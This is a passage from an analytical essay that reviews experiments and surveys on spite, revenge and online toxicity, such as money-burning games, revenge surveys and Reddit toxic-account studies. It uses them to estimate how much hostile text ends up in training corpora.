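Abbink and Sadrieh ended their paper by asking whether some people are "good" and others "bad", or whether the same person can be either, depending on the situation. One choice per person can't answer this, so Staněk and his co-authors had each student make several. After the ordinary game, students said what they would do to a new partner who had burned in that game, and to one who had not. Each student also received 30 crowns and could burn 30 of the 60 crowns held by someone who had no decision to make. Burning would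 equalise their payoffs, but it could not be a response to anything the other person had done or might do.

| Type | Partner who burned | Partner who didn't burn | Richer, inactive partner | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | Burn | Burn | Burn | 1.7% |
| Averse to inequality | Burn | Don't burn | Burn | 6% |
| Reciprocal | Burn | Don't burn | Don't burn | 45% |
| Nice | Don't burn | Don't burn | Don't burn | 45.3% |

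The remaining 2% made inconsistent choices. Spite here includes wanting to come out ahead as well as wanting the other person to suffer, so even among the five students (1.7%) classed as spiteful, some may not have wanted harm for its own sake. All five burned in the ordinary game, but so did 21 others, 15 of whom were reciprocal types who would not burn if their partner didn't. Counting everyone who burned in the ordinary game as spiteful would give 26 students instead of five.

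The reciprocal types are vengeful, in the terms used so far, because they would burn the money of someone who had burned money, even though they gained nothing and wouldn't play with that person again. The 45% comes from choices that students made in advance, and the meta-analysis suggests that this method inflates destruction. Even so, a difference of this size fits the view of Macé and his co-authors that people often want to punish wrongdoing but rarely want to harm others unconditionally.

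Kimbrough and Reiss found far more spite in an experiment where retaliation was impossible. Participants took part in 16 auctions. In each, the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, and a loser could then buy an identical item at a fixed price. After a first round of bidding, everyone learned the highest bid and submitted a final bid. A participant who did not want to win could raise a losing bid to just below the leader's, which made the winner pay more. This was free and undetectable, and it carried no risk of winning.

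Of 45 participants, six never did any harm, and the other 39 raised a losing bid at least once. Five did the greatest possible harm at every opportunity. Thirteen did the greatest possible harm at least half the time, and fourteen did none at least half the time. Most people were fairly consistent, either usually doing as much harm as they could or usually doing none.

Five out of 45 is 11%, more than six times the share of students who burned money at every chance in the Czech experiment, although harming others cost nothing in both. The auction probably made spite easier, because pushing up a price looks like normal bidding, while burning someone's money is plainly an attack. Some participants may also have raised their bids without thinking much about the winner. Kimbrough and Reiss respond that careless bidders would have spread their bids across the whole range, but most bids were at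 one extreme or the other.

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2018), Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk sorted people into types by fitting a statistical model to their choices, without defining the groups in advance. Two of the three types valued other people's payoffs, to different degrees. The third, which they call behindness averse, counted another person's gain as a considerable loss when that person was ahead, and otherwise behaved selfishly. People stayed in the same type over time. No type wanted to harm others regardless of who was ahead, which seems to conflict with the auction results. But a model with only three types may miss a group as small as 2% and assign its members to the other types. Behindness-averse people might also have been quite spiteful in the auctions, where they were losing.

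The minority is larger in experiments with punishment. In *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment* (2019), Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni used a similar method on an experiment in which people contributed to a common pool and could then punish each other. They classed 35.3% of participants as antisocial punishers, who punished both free riders (people who gave little or nothing) and people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The other 64.7% punished only free riders. The antisocial punishers' motive is uncertain. Kimbrough and Reiss warn that people may punish in such games to show dissatisfaction and so encourage cooperation later.

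The same person can be generous in one game and destructive in another. Prediger and colleagues had livestock herders in Namibia play both a joy-of-destruction game and a game in which they could contribute to a common pool. Among those who destroyed another's money, 16% had contributed more than the median. Jeon and Mago suggest that some people may enjoy having an effect on others, whether good or bad. If so, their destructiveness in a game where they can only harm others is weak evidence of what they would do if they could also help.

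Together, these experiments suggest that only perhaps 2% to 11% of people harm others whenever they can, while many more do so when the setting provokes them or gives them an excuse. Each end of that range comes from just five people, and the evidence on types is thinner outside universities. Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024) point out in *The Missing Type* that research on social preferences relies mainly on students.

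### The chance to harm

All of these rates apply to people who already have an opportunity to harm someone. The experimenter provides a stranger, a cheap way to hurt them and protection from the consequences. In everyday life, people could be nasty when they buy bread, take a bus or answer an email, but they seldom have such an easy chance.

The odds formula for turning acts into text used $a$ for the share of choices that are spiteful, counting only choices in which someone could do harm. To cover all text about how people treat each other, we have to count every interaction. Let $o$ be the share of interactions that offer a chance like the one in the laboratory, and $h$ the share of those chances that people take. If nobody is spiteful in the remaining interactions, then

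$$a = o \times h$$

Suppose people have a chance to act spitefully in one interaction out of 100 and take 11% of those chances, as in the one-sided game that Chowdhury and colleagues ran. Then $a$, the share of interactions that are spiteful, is 0.11%. If people write ten times as much about a spiteful act as about any other interaction ($R = 10$) and developers filter nothing, about 1.1% of the text will be about spite. Using the laboratory rate of 11% as $a$ would give 55%.

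The table repeats the calculation for two more laboratory rates, 4% (Slovak students deciding alone) and 29% (the average from the meta-analysis). The frequencies of opportunity are illustrations, since none of these experiments measured how often such chances arise outside the laboratory.

| How often a chance arises | People take 4% of chances | People take 11% | People take 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
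| Every interaction | 29% | 55% | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.9% | 10% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.29% |

The result varies by a factor of about seven at most across a row, but by a factor of several hundred down a column. Even if more money-burning experiments settled whether the right laboratory rate is 4% or 29%, we would still not know within a factor of a hundred how much spite to expect in text.

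The table does exaggerate the effect of opportunity in one respect, because it keeps $R$ at 10 throughout. People write very little about buying bread. Counting all those uneventful interactions lowers the average amount of text per interaction, which raises $R$. Imagine 10,000 interactions, of which 100 offer a chance to harm. People take 11 of the chances and resist 89. If they write 10 words about each spiteful act, one word about each chance they resist, and one word for every ten uneventful interactions, the total is

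$$11 \times 10 + 89 \times 1 + 9{,}900 \times 0.1 = 1{,}189 \text{ words}$$

Of these, 110 words, or 9.3%, concern spite. That is far below 55% but more than eight times the 1.1% in the table. $R$ is about 93 here because we are now comparing spite with everything people do to each other, not just with the temptations they resist.

The laboratory rate may also differ from how often people harm others when they get the chance in ordinary life, where they can usually do something kind instead, or walk away. Watson and colleagues note that the experiments behind the usual range of 10% to 40% seldom offered an altruistic choice. When Bauer and his co-authors added one in a further experiment with 3,349 adults, the overall level of destruction was lower than in their comparable sample without it. They take this as a reason to be cautious about the high rates in games where people can only harm.

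Field and online experiments suggest the opposite correction. Karakostas and his co-authors found that people destroyed more in both than in the laboratory, by around 15% in field experiments, and they see this as support for the laboratory results. Destruction also occurs when researchers run the game with farmers or refugees, which is reassuring. But researchers arranged the choice for these participants too, so such experiments are better evidence about $h$ than about $o$.

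People also have some control over how many opportunities they get, unlike participants in a money-burning game. Someone who enjoys hurting others can look for a job, a family quarrel or an online forum that offers plenty of chances, and a gentle person can avoid such situations. If 2% of people had a chance in a tenth of their interactions and took every one, they alone would bring $a$ to 0.2%, nearly double the 0.11% in the example.

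## Do people take the revenge they wish for and tell stories about?

People can harm someone only when they have the opportunity, but they can wish for harm at any time and write the wish down in seconds. A man whose business partner cheated him can post "I hope he loses everything" every evening for a year and never go near him. So to estimate how much spiteful wishing a corpus contains, we need to know how many such wishes people have for each one they carry out.

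### How many people have the wish?

Thoughts of killing are the best-studied case, and they are common. In a 1993 study, Kenrick and Sheets asked American undergraduates about fantasies of killing someone. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a paper on a questionnaire about violent thoughts, reports that 68% had had at least one. The study's abstract, reprinted on the blog Barking Up the Wrong Tree, gives 73% for men and 66% for women, and in a second round 79% for men and 58% for women.

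The psychologist David Buss found even higher rates, 91% of men and 84% of women, in a study of 5,000 people described in the University of Texas at Austin's *Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes* (2005). His sample included 375 murderers, but they were only 7.5% of it, too few to explain the result.

These are lifetime figures, so someone who imagined a murder once at fifteen counts the same as someone who imagines one every day. Rates over shorter periods are lower. *The association of polyvictimization with violent ideations in late adolescence* (Eisner, Averdijk and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 14% of adults had thought or daydreamed about physically hurting someone in the past two months. It also cites a long-running study of children who started school in Zurich in 2004. In that study, 13% of participants at age 17 had thought in the past month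 about killing someone they knew, and 36% had thought about using violence to get back at someone who had harmed them.

A University of Cambridge press release says instead that about 25% of the boys and 13% of the girls had imagined killing someone they knew. Those rates can't average to 13% overall, so the press release and the overall figure may be based on different questions, as the questionnaire has three about killing.

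Most of these thoughts seem to be vengeful rather than spiteful in the general sense. The questionnaire asks about hitting somebody for no particular reason, but according to *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025), people more typically imagine responding to a threat, a humiliation or a danger to a friend or relative. In the 2021 paper, young people who had suffered more kinds of mistreatment in the past year had more violent thoughts, even after the researchers accounted for the young people's aggression two years earlier.

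Violent thoughts also become less common with age. At 17, 60% of participants reported at least one in the past month, but by 20 the share had fallen to 40%. By 24 it had fallen further among men, but not among women. A forum of teenagers may therefore contain more violent wishes than an equally large forum of middle-aged people.

The thoughts are unevenly distributed too, with most participants scoring near zero and a few scoring very high. People who scored high at 17 tended to score high again at 20. If the people who fantasise most also write the most, a small number of authors could have written most of the violent wishes in a corpus.

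### How many people act on it?

Almost nobody who imagines a murder commits one. The global murder rate in 2022 was 6.1 per 100,000 people, or about 0.5 per 100,000 each month, according to *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male*, a psychiatric case report. If 13% of people thought about killing someone they knew in a given month, as the Zurich teenagers did, there would be about 25,000 such people for every murder. Teenagers have more of these thoughts than adults, so the true ratio may be lower. But even if only 1% of people had the thought in a given month, there would be about 2,000 of them for every murder.

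Ordinary revenge is less extreme, and people take it far more often. In *Situational Precursors of Revenge*, Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues asked 1,767 members of a panel that represents the Dutch population whether they had ever felt vengeful towards someone and, if so, whether they had ever taken revenge.

| Answer | People | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Never felt vengeful | 597 | 34% |
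| Felt vengeful but never took revenge | 722 | 41% |
| Took revenge at least once | 440 | 25% |

The breakdown leaves out eight people. About two thirds of the participants had wanted revenge, and 38% of those had taken it at some point. The number in the first row may be too high, because people who said they had never felt vengeful could skip the rest of the questionnaire and still get paid.

The 38% is a share of people, not of wishes. If each of the 1,162 people who had felt vengeful had felt that way ten times, and each person who took revenge had done so once, people would have acted on only 3.8% of their wishes. The survey didn't count wishes, so ten is only an illustration.

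Asking people about one incident comes closer to measuring how often a wish for revenge leads to action. Crombag, Rassin and Horselenberg (2003), in *On vengeance*, asked 513 mostly young people to think of a recent incident that had made them feel vengeful and say whether they had acted on it. Only a minority had, mostly to restore a balance of power that the offence had upset. The kind of harm they suffered made no significant difference to whether they acted. Most people made peace with the offender, and many let the matter drop, according to a review quoted in Mind Hacks' *Revenge is not sweet* (2014). But people probably remember serious incidents better than trivial ones, so even this approach misses many passing wishes.

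### Imaginary money and imaginary murders

Experiments with imaginary money seem to contradict the idea that people rarely do what they imagine. If that idea is right, we might expect people to destroy far more in a game with pretend money than in one with real money. Masclet and Rebiere (2023) tested this in *Comparing Real and Hypothetical Incentives in Giving and Money Burning Experiments*, using a money-burning game and two giving games. The participants were working adults in continuing education. Some played for real money and others for hypothetical money.

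Jeon and Mago report that real money slightly reduced destruction but did not change the pattern of choices. Whether or not the money was real, people responded in the same direction when destroying became more expensive or when the players started with different amounts.

"Slightly" may understate the difference. *Do Real Stakes Always Matter?*, an earlier version of the study, reports significant quantitative differences in most individual decisions. But a statistically significant difference can be small, and those decisions include giving money as well as burning it. The safest conclusion is that hypothetical games show what makes people more or less destructive but do not reliably measure the rate of destruction.

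The gap could also look too small if participants don't believe that hypothetical money is hypothetical. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* examined games in which one person decides how much money to share with another. In one of its studies, many of the 299 participants expected real payment even after reading standard instructions that the money was hypothetical. If Masclet and Rebiere's participants made the same mistake, some of those in the hypothetical group made their choices expecting real payment.

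In the same paper, people with £1 to share behaved about the same whether the money was real or not, but with £5 they were more selfish when it was real. Most money-burning games involve small sums, so they may miss differences that would appear if people had more to lose.

But these problems are too small to explain why imaginary murders outnumber real ones by thousands to one. The main reason is that the two comparisons change different things. When the money in a money-burning game is real, the player pays a little money and a stranger loses a little, but the player still faces no angry victim, police or gossip. Someone who carries out a revenge fantasy faces all three, as well as the effort of doing it and any guilt afterwards.

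A player destroys when the satisfactions of harming exceed the cost $c$. Suppose 100 people have each been wronged. Forty don't want revenge. Among the other 60, revenge would be worth €1 to one person, €2 to the next, and so on up to €60. Imagining revenge costs nothing, so all 60 imagine it.

| Cost of revenge | People who take it |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fantasy) | 60 |
| €2 (a cheap, anonymous game) | 58 |
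| €55 (a real enemy who can hit back) | 5 |

Only two people act differently in the game than in their fantasies, but 55 act differently when they face a real enemy, even though no one wants revenge any less. The gap between imagined and actual revenge can therefore be small in the laboratory and huge outside it.

People also want to hurt a real enemy more than an anonymous stranger. Jeon and Mago report that in the one-sided game Chowdhury and colleagues ran with over 400 Americans, both Democrats and Republicans destroyed more when they learned the other person's political affiliation, though Republicans did so only when they didn't also know that person's income. So dislike of the target seems to increase destruction when people lose nothing by it. For actual revenge to stay rare, what people stand to lose by harming a real enemy would have to outweigh this extra motive.

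### What separates avengers from everyone else

If consequences and opportunity decide whether people take revenge, avengers should differ from other people more in their circumstances than in their anger. Elshout and colleagues tested this by asking people to describe either a time when they took revenge or a time when they wanted to but held back. They randomly assigned one of these to each person who had taken revenge at least once, so personality was unlikely to explain any difference between the two randomly assigned groups. People who had never taken revenge all described a time when they held back. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 139 accounts of revenge and 782 of holding back.

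The offences avengers had suffered were, if anything, slightly milder than those described by people who had never taken revenge. Both groups reported similar levels of anger, humiliation and vengeful feeling. But avengers rated their chance to react at the time higher (3.69 against 2.96 on a seven-point scale). Their offenders were more often friends and less often strangers (7% against 13%), and a stranger may be hard to find again. Avengers also more often reported that someone had rejected or excluded them.

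People who remember taking revenge may, in hindsight, also remember having had a good chance to take it, which could explain part of the difference in opportunity. Still, the similar ratings for vengeful feeling suggest that how strongly someone wants revenge is a poor guide to whether they will take it. A furious post about an ex-husband, for example, is weak evidence that the writer took revenge on him.

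It is also unclear whether fantasies lead to revenge or take its place. In the Univers interview *Researching revenge, one payback story at a time*, Elshout says this is an open question. People might fantasise to get over a hurtful event, or they might already be planning what to do. If they fantasise to get over it, a corpus full of revenge wishes could come from people who were calming down.

### What happens after revenge

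Many people still wish for revenge after they have taken it. In Crombag and colleagues' study, 58% of those who took revenge felt satisfaction and 16% felt triumph, but only 19% said that their vengeful feelings had gone completely, compared with 40% of those who had not taken revenge. These figures come from The Dish's *Revenge Isn’t Sweet* (2014), a blog post that quotes the same review.

The post follows Mind Hacks in calling revenge counterproductive, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. Crombag and colleagues concluded only that vengeful feelings faded no faster after revenge. People were not randomly assigned to take revenge, so those who did may have been harder to placate to begin with. The Dutch survey counts against that explanation because it found no difference in initial vengeful feeling. It also found that people who took revenge had brooded less about the offence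 than those who held back (4.39 against 4.81 on a seven-point scale), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that revenge prolongs resentment.

In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* suggests a way to reconcile the two, arguing that revenge may reduce aggressive thoughts and behaviour while making people feel worse. Someone who has taken revenge on a former friend could then stop plotting against him but still write bitterly about him. A corpus could contain a complaint written before a single act of revenge, a story about the act and years of resentful posts afterwards.

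### The avenger's story and the target's

People are also much more likely to say they have suffered revenge than to say they have taken it. Before their main survey, Elshout and colleagues asked 200 workers on an online job platform whether they could recall being the victim of revenge, and 152 (76%) could. In the Dutch panel, only 25% said they had ever taken revenge.

The two samples are very different, and one person can take revenge on several others. If each avenger had three victims, 25% of people could account for the revenge experienced by 75%. But some of the gap may come from how people interpret events. Someone who ignores a friend after a quarrel may think they just need space, while the friend sees it as revenge.

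Victims also said they had felt about as much surprise as anger, and more of either than fear or sadness. A person who never noticed giving offence will see the revenge as an unprovoked attack. If he writes about it, he may describe it as spite, while the avenger would describe it as a response to a wrong. The same act could therefore appear in a corpus as both spite and vengeance.

People who want revenge overrate the wrongs done to them. In the Dutch survey, people who had felt vengeful rated the offence's severity at an average of 6.03 out of 7. Three outsiders rated the same offences at only 3.59, even though they had only the offended person's side of the story. The gap appeared whether or not the person had taken revenge. In both groups, the most common offence was an annoyance, such as selfish behaviour, rather than betrayal or violence. Training text that includes such accounts contains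 many minor offences described as grave.

Many people who take revenge don't tell the story. Elshout and colleagues asked 221 people to describe their own revenge, and 82 (37%) gave answers that the researchers couldn't use. Some described nothing, for example, and others described a time when they had not taken revenge. Among people asked about a time when they held back from revenge, only 17% gave an unusable answer. Some avengers may have forgotten the details, but embarrassment could also explain the difference. If people are reluctant to describe their revenge even in a paid survey, much of it probably goes unmentioned in ordinary conversation and published writing.

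Hospital records suggest that people are even more reluctant to disclose murderous thoughts. The psychiatric case report cites an analysis that found homicidal thoughts in only 0.25% of a large sample of American emergency department records, a small fraction of the rates in questionnaires. Doctors don't ask every emergency patient about such thoughts, and patients who have them may fear the consequences of admitting it.

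People post accounts of their own revenge to Reddit communities such as r/ProRevenge and r/pettyrevenge. They decide whether to post and which story to tell, and they have reason to pick one in which the offender deserved it and the plan worked, rather than one in which the revenge was clumsy or they regretted it. Readers usually can't check whether a story is true, and someone who invents one can choose its ending. The forums also preserve petty acts that would otherwise go unrecorded, such as hiding a rude flatmate's favourite mug.

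### Wishes and stories in the same corpus

The odds formula for turning acts into text doesn't cover wishes, because it counts only what people did. To see how wishes and stories might compare, suppose that people have 10,000 wishes for revenge and act on 4% of them, which gives 400 acts. They post about 1% of the wishes, in 20 tokens each, and about 10% of the acts, in 500 tokens each:

| | Posts | Tokens |
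|---|---|---|
| Wishes | 100 | 2,000 |
| True stories of revenge | 40 | 20,000 |

Wishes make up 71% of the posts but only 9% of the tokens, and stories make up most of the tokens. Counting each vengeful post as an act would greatly overestimate how many acts people reported. Token counts could also obscure how many more people had only made a wish.

These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If people acted on 0.4% of their wishes instead of 4%, there would be only four true stories, and they would contain the same number of tokens as the wishes.

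## Who writes the hostile text online?

Far fewer social media users write vicious comments than Americans tend to think. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 Americans across three studies. They asked what share of active accounts on Reddit, a large discussion site, had posted a severely toxic comment in an 18-month period. Participants guessed about 41% on average, but the figure from Reddit data was 3.1%.

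Forum threads can end up in training corpora. If the hostility in those threads comes from a few people rather than many, the amount of hostile text depends mainly on how much those few write, and a survey of the whole population could miss them.

In one of the studies, 185 respondents judged 20 real Reddit comments, half of them severely toxic according to a toxicity classifier. They were good at picking out the toxic ones, yet all but eight still overestimated how many users post such comments. Lee and her co-authors conclude that respondents had understood the definition. But respondents may have used a milder standard when estimating the number of users, even if they could tell a vicious comment from a harmless one. People also overestimate small groups in general. The first study's respondents guessed that 36.5% of Facebook users had shared ten or more false news articles, when the true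 figure was below 0.5%.

### Several percentages from one website

The 3.1% comes from *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2023). Kumar, Hancock and colleagues collected comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and removed those that were not in English, very short or very long, which left 1.8 billion comments by 32.1 million accounts. They scored each comment with Google's Perspective classifier and excluded communities marked as adult, where consensual sexual talk often got high scores. They called an account abusive if any of its comments scored above 0.9 out of 1 for severe toxicity, and found 929,000 such accounts.

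| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Accounts with at least one comment scoring above 0.9 | 3.1% |
| Comments of any kind by those accounts | 33.3% |
| Toxic comments | 0.8% |
| Comments scoring above 0.9 | 0.09% |
| Accounts that commented in a thread containing a toxic comment | 55.2% |

The 33.3% is easy to misread as the share of comments that were toxic. It covers everything the abusive accounts wrote, including film recommendations and help with homework. Of their 559 million comments, 14 million were toxic, or 2.5%. (The paper gives 2.9%, which is also its figure for the median abusive account.)

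Lee and her co-authors come close to this misreading. Respondents in their first study guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of all content, close to the true 33.3%. The researchers suggest that people may encounter toxic content at roughly the expected volume but attribute it to too many users. But the 33.3% includes everything those accounts wrote, toxic or not, and anyone who believed that a third of Reddit comments were toxic would overestimate by a factor of about 40. The last row of the table may explain the high guesses better. Hostile comments are rare, but over half of all accounts have taken part in a thread that contained one.

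### Moving the cut-off

A score of 0.9 means roughly that nine readers out of ten would find the comment severely toxic. Lee and colleagues went back to the Reddit data and counted accounts again with lower cut-offs:

| Lowest score that counts as severely toxic | Share of accounts with at least one such comment |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.1% |
| 0.80 | 13.9% |
| 0.70 | 20.6% |
| 0.60 | 29.4% |
| 0.50 | 33.1% |

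The hostile minority therefore makes up between one in 32 and one in three accounts, depending on the cut-off. The average guess of 41% is too high at every cut-off, though much less so at 0.50.

The lower cut-offs also catch many harmless comments, so the 33.1% is too high. Kumar and his co-authors hand-checked samples of comments that scored above 0.5 from accounts that had never scored above 0.9, and judged only 19% of them toxic. But if that rate is typical of the ten million accounts that the lowest cut-off adds, at least two million of those accounts wrote something toxic, which would roughly triple the 3.1%.

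The Reddit study also used two cut-offs. Once an account had scored above 0.9, all its comments above 0.8 counted as toxic, but the same comment from any other account did not. The researchers had good reason to do this, since their hand check confirmed as toxic 72% of the comments above 0.8 from abusive accounts and at most 29% of those from others. But it means the 3.1% of accounts classed as abusive wrote all the toxic comments by definition.

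Lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80 gives an estimate of how much the rule leaves out. It adds 3.8 million accounts, each with at least one uncounted comment. If 29% of those comments were really toxic, that adds about 1.1 million toxic comments to the roughly 10 million from the abusive accounts, based on their 72% confirmation rate. The 3.1% of accounts that are abusive would then have written at most 90% of the toxic comments. That is still a large share, but it could be lower because other accounts may have written more than one such comment each.

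### How much concentration would chance produce?

An account that posts more has more chances to post something toxic. Suppose that every comment on a site has the same probability $p$ of being toxic, whoever writes it. The probability that an account with $n$ comments has at least one toxic comment is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, a researcher would flag an account with 10 comments 1% of the time, one with 100 comments 9.5% of the time, and one with 1,000 comments 63% of the time, even though the people behind these accounts could have the same character.

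This alone can produce a result like Reddit's. If a forum has 990 accounts that write 10 comments each and 10 accounts that write 1,000 each, and $p$ is 0.1%, a researcher would expect to flag about ten of the quiet accounts and six of the busy ones, or 1.6% of all accounts. Because the six busy ones write so much, the flagged accounts would have written 32% of all comments. So the 3.1% of accounts that wrote 33.3% of Reddit's comments may differ from other accounts only in how much they comment.

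On Reddit, the actual share of comments scoring above 0.9 is 0.09%, close to the rate in the example. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that 931,000 accounts had at least one comment above 0.9, 332,000 had two or more, and 84,000 had five or more. So 64% of the flagged accounts had exactly one such comment.

Kumar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much an account posts and how toxic it is, and they argue from this that toxicity is not simply a product of heavy use. But if every comment were equally likely to be toxic, whoever wrote it, busy accounts would post more toxic comments than quiet ones but not a higher share. The correlation would then also be near zero, provided that "how toxic" means the share of an account's comments that are toxic.

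Other figures do show that some accounts are far more hostile than others. In 18,700 of the abusive accounts with more than 100 comments, at least 10% of the comments were toxic. If every comment had the same 0.8% chance of being toxic, only about one in 100 million accounts with 100 comments would have ten or more toxic ones. Reddit had 32 million accounts, so we would expect none.

This could still partly depend on where people comment. On r/RoastMe, for example, people invite strangers to insult them, so regulars there will have high scores without wishing anyone ill. But some people seem to be hostile in more than one community. According to PsyPost's *Politically engaged Redditors tend to be more toxic even in non-political subreddits*, a study of comments by 6.3 million users found that those active in partisan communities were also more toxic elsewhere.

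In the study of abusive accounts, the typical account was toxic in only 13% of the communities where it commented. Kumar and his co-authors suggest that people may choose where to be nasty. However, the low percentage may partly reflect how few toxic comments each account made. The median abusive account made six toxic comments and took part in 27 communities, so even if each toxic comment had appeared in a different community, it could have been toxic in only 22% of them.

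### Occasional and serial offenders

Kumar and his co-authors sorted abusive accounts into three types according to how often they were toxic, in how many communities, and whether they broke the local norms. They could classify 489,000 accounts this way, about half the total.

| Type | Share of abusive accounts | Median number of comments | Median toxic share | Share of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
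| Occasional | 71% | 521 | 2.4% | 71% |
| Moderate | 24% | 144 | 7.2% | 26% |
| Serial | 4.3% | 25 | 18% | 3.1% |

The serial accounts have the highest proportion of toxic comments, but they write so little that they contribute only about 3% of all toxic comments. Most toxic comments come from frequent commenters who are civil 97% of the time. A filter that removed only the serial accounts would therefore leave nearly all the toxic comments.

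Medians don't show the few prolific hostile writers. About 16,000 accounts, or 0.05% of accounts, wrote at least 100 toxic comments each. Together they wrote at least 1.6 million toxic comments, or 11% of the total. That is a disproportionate share, but far from most of the toxic text.

The table counts accounts, however, so one person can appear in it more than once. Someone who keeps a polite account for a hobby and opens a throwaway account to abuse strangers would appear as one harmless user and one serial offender. Some toxic comments may also not have an angry human author. One of the four spikes in toxicity during the study came from an automated campaign against a bot that encouraged kinder language.

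### From people to text

A group's share of the text equals its share of the people multiplied by how much its members write compared with the average person. To get the hostile share of the text, we also need to know how much of what they write is hostile:

$$T = m \times v \times f$$

Here $m$ is the group's share of people, $v$ is its members' average output divided by everyone's average output, and $f$ is the share of the group's text that is hostile. $T$ is the share of all text that is hostile and written by the group. If several groups write hostile text, we add their values of $T$.

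Reddit's abusive accounts are 3.1% of the total and write 33.3% of the comments, so $v$ is 33.3 divided by 3.1, or 10.7. With $f$ at 2.5%,

$$T = 0.031 \times 10.7 \times 0.025 \approx 0.8\%$$

A survey that asked Reddit users whether they had ever posted something vicious would aim to measure $m$, while a count of the text measures $T$. Neither can replace the other without information about $v$ and $f$, and a random sample of users would include few of the busiest writers.

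$m$ also grows the longer a study runs, because an account that has behaved well for 18 months may post something toxic in the nineteenth. $T$ does not grow if people's habits stay the same. A ten-year study would probably count well over 3.1% of accounts as toxic, even if the site were no more toxic.

The 0.8% is a share of comments, and the share of tokens may be quite different. Kumar and his co-authors excluded comments longer than 300 characters because classifiers handle long text badly, so their count misses long rants.

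The formula also shows that filtering a corpus by author would remove mostly harmless text. Dropping every abusive account would remove 559 million comments, of which only 14 million are toxic, or about 39 harmless comments for each toxic one.

### Fights between communities

Quarrels between whole communities look even more concentrated. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018; a different Kumar) studied 36,000 Reddit communities over 40 months and found that fewer than 1% of them started 74% of the conflicts. A conflict meant that someone in one community posted a hostile link to a thread in another, and members of the first community followed the link to comment there. In one case, a member of r/conspiracy called the people in a thread on r/Documentaries brainwashed idiots, and several others left angry comments there.

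Lee and her co-authors cite this result as evidence that a small group of users produces most harmful content. But the result is about communities, some of which have a huge number of members, and it covers a narrow kind of conflict. There were only 1,809 conflicts in all, so even if no community had started more than one, 5% of the communities would have started all of them.

Fewer than 0.1% of communities started 38% of the conflicts, or about 19 or more each. Community size probably explains some of this concentration. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018), which measured conflict differently, found that larger communities are more likely to be involved in several conflicts because they have more users, and that most of these conflicts are minor.

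The people who start a fight also write only part of the hostile text. Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues found that very active members posted the hostile links, while less active members carried out the attacks. In the previous month, attackers had used angry words 1.2 times as often as comparable members, and defenders had used them 2.2 times as often as their own comparison group. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* found that 77.2% of conflicts ran in both directions. A corpus would therefore contain the targets' replies as well as the attacks, and many of those replies may be vengeful.

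### Are hostile people online hostile offline?

If the internet made ordinary people vicious, we could learn little about online text from in-person or laboratory experiments. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, ran eight studies with 8,434 participants to test whether it does. They considered three reasons online discussion might seem nastier: people might behave worse there, nasty people might be more likely to take part, or observers might get a distorted impression.

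Bor and Petersen found no evidence that people change for the worse online, and only limited evidence that nasty people are more likely to take part there. The hostile participants were status-driven people who were drawn to politics and were equally hostile online and offline. The study also offers some initial evidence that online discussions feel more hostile partly because more people can see their behaviour. Six people might hear an insult at a family dinner, but thousands may read the same insult in a popular thread, and it can end up in a training corpus.

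The comparison relies on self-reports, as Aarhus University's *The internet does not turn people into trolls* makes clear. People willing to admit to being rude online may also be more willing to admit to being rude in person, which would make their online and in-person behaviour look more alike than they are. Later surveys share this weakness. For *Social media users experience more political hostility*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. According to PsyPost's *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*, in all 30 countries people who were hostile online were also hostile face to face.

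In *The offline roots of online hostility*, Hebbelstrup Rye Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen linked Danish Twitter users' posts to government registers, which avoids the problem of self-report. More hostile users had many more criminal verdicts than less hostile ones and were more likely to have spent time in foster care. Moving house often as a child and having divorced parents did not predict hostility.

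But people with better school grades and higher-status parents were also more hostile on average, which the researchers attribute to their greater engagement in politics. A criminal record suggests a difference in temperament, while political engagement suggests that someone gets into arguments more often. Both can add hostile text to a corpus, but only temperament has much to do with a taste for harm.

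Events matter as well as temperament. Hebbelstrup Rye Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove all the major shifts in political hostility on Twitter during the American election year of 2020. On Reddit, the toxic share of comments rose from 0.7% to 0.9% after the murder of George Floyd. According to the 2022 version of the Reddit study, the number of active abusive accounts hardly changed, and 90% of them wrote at least as many toxic comments as before. So the rise came mostly from people who already wrote toxic comments. The group of hostile people may be fairly stable even when the amount of hostility changes, and a corpus collected in a month when people are angrier will contain more hostile text.

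### Is this the spiteful minority from the experiments?

The similarity between the 3.1% of Reddit accounts and the 2% to 11% of people who harm others at every opportunity in money experiments depends on how the studies were designed. A different cut-off would have given 14% or 33%, and a longer study would have given more than 3.1%.

The students classed as spiteful in the Czech experiment also behaved differently from abusive Reddit accounts. The students burned money every time they could, while the typical abusive account was toxic in about one comment out of 35. The closest online counterpart to those students would be the accounts that wrote only toxic comments, which made up 1.3% of abusive accounts, or about 0.04% of all accounts. Many of them had written only around five comments. Even this comparison is loose, because most comments don't involve deciding whether to hurt someone.

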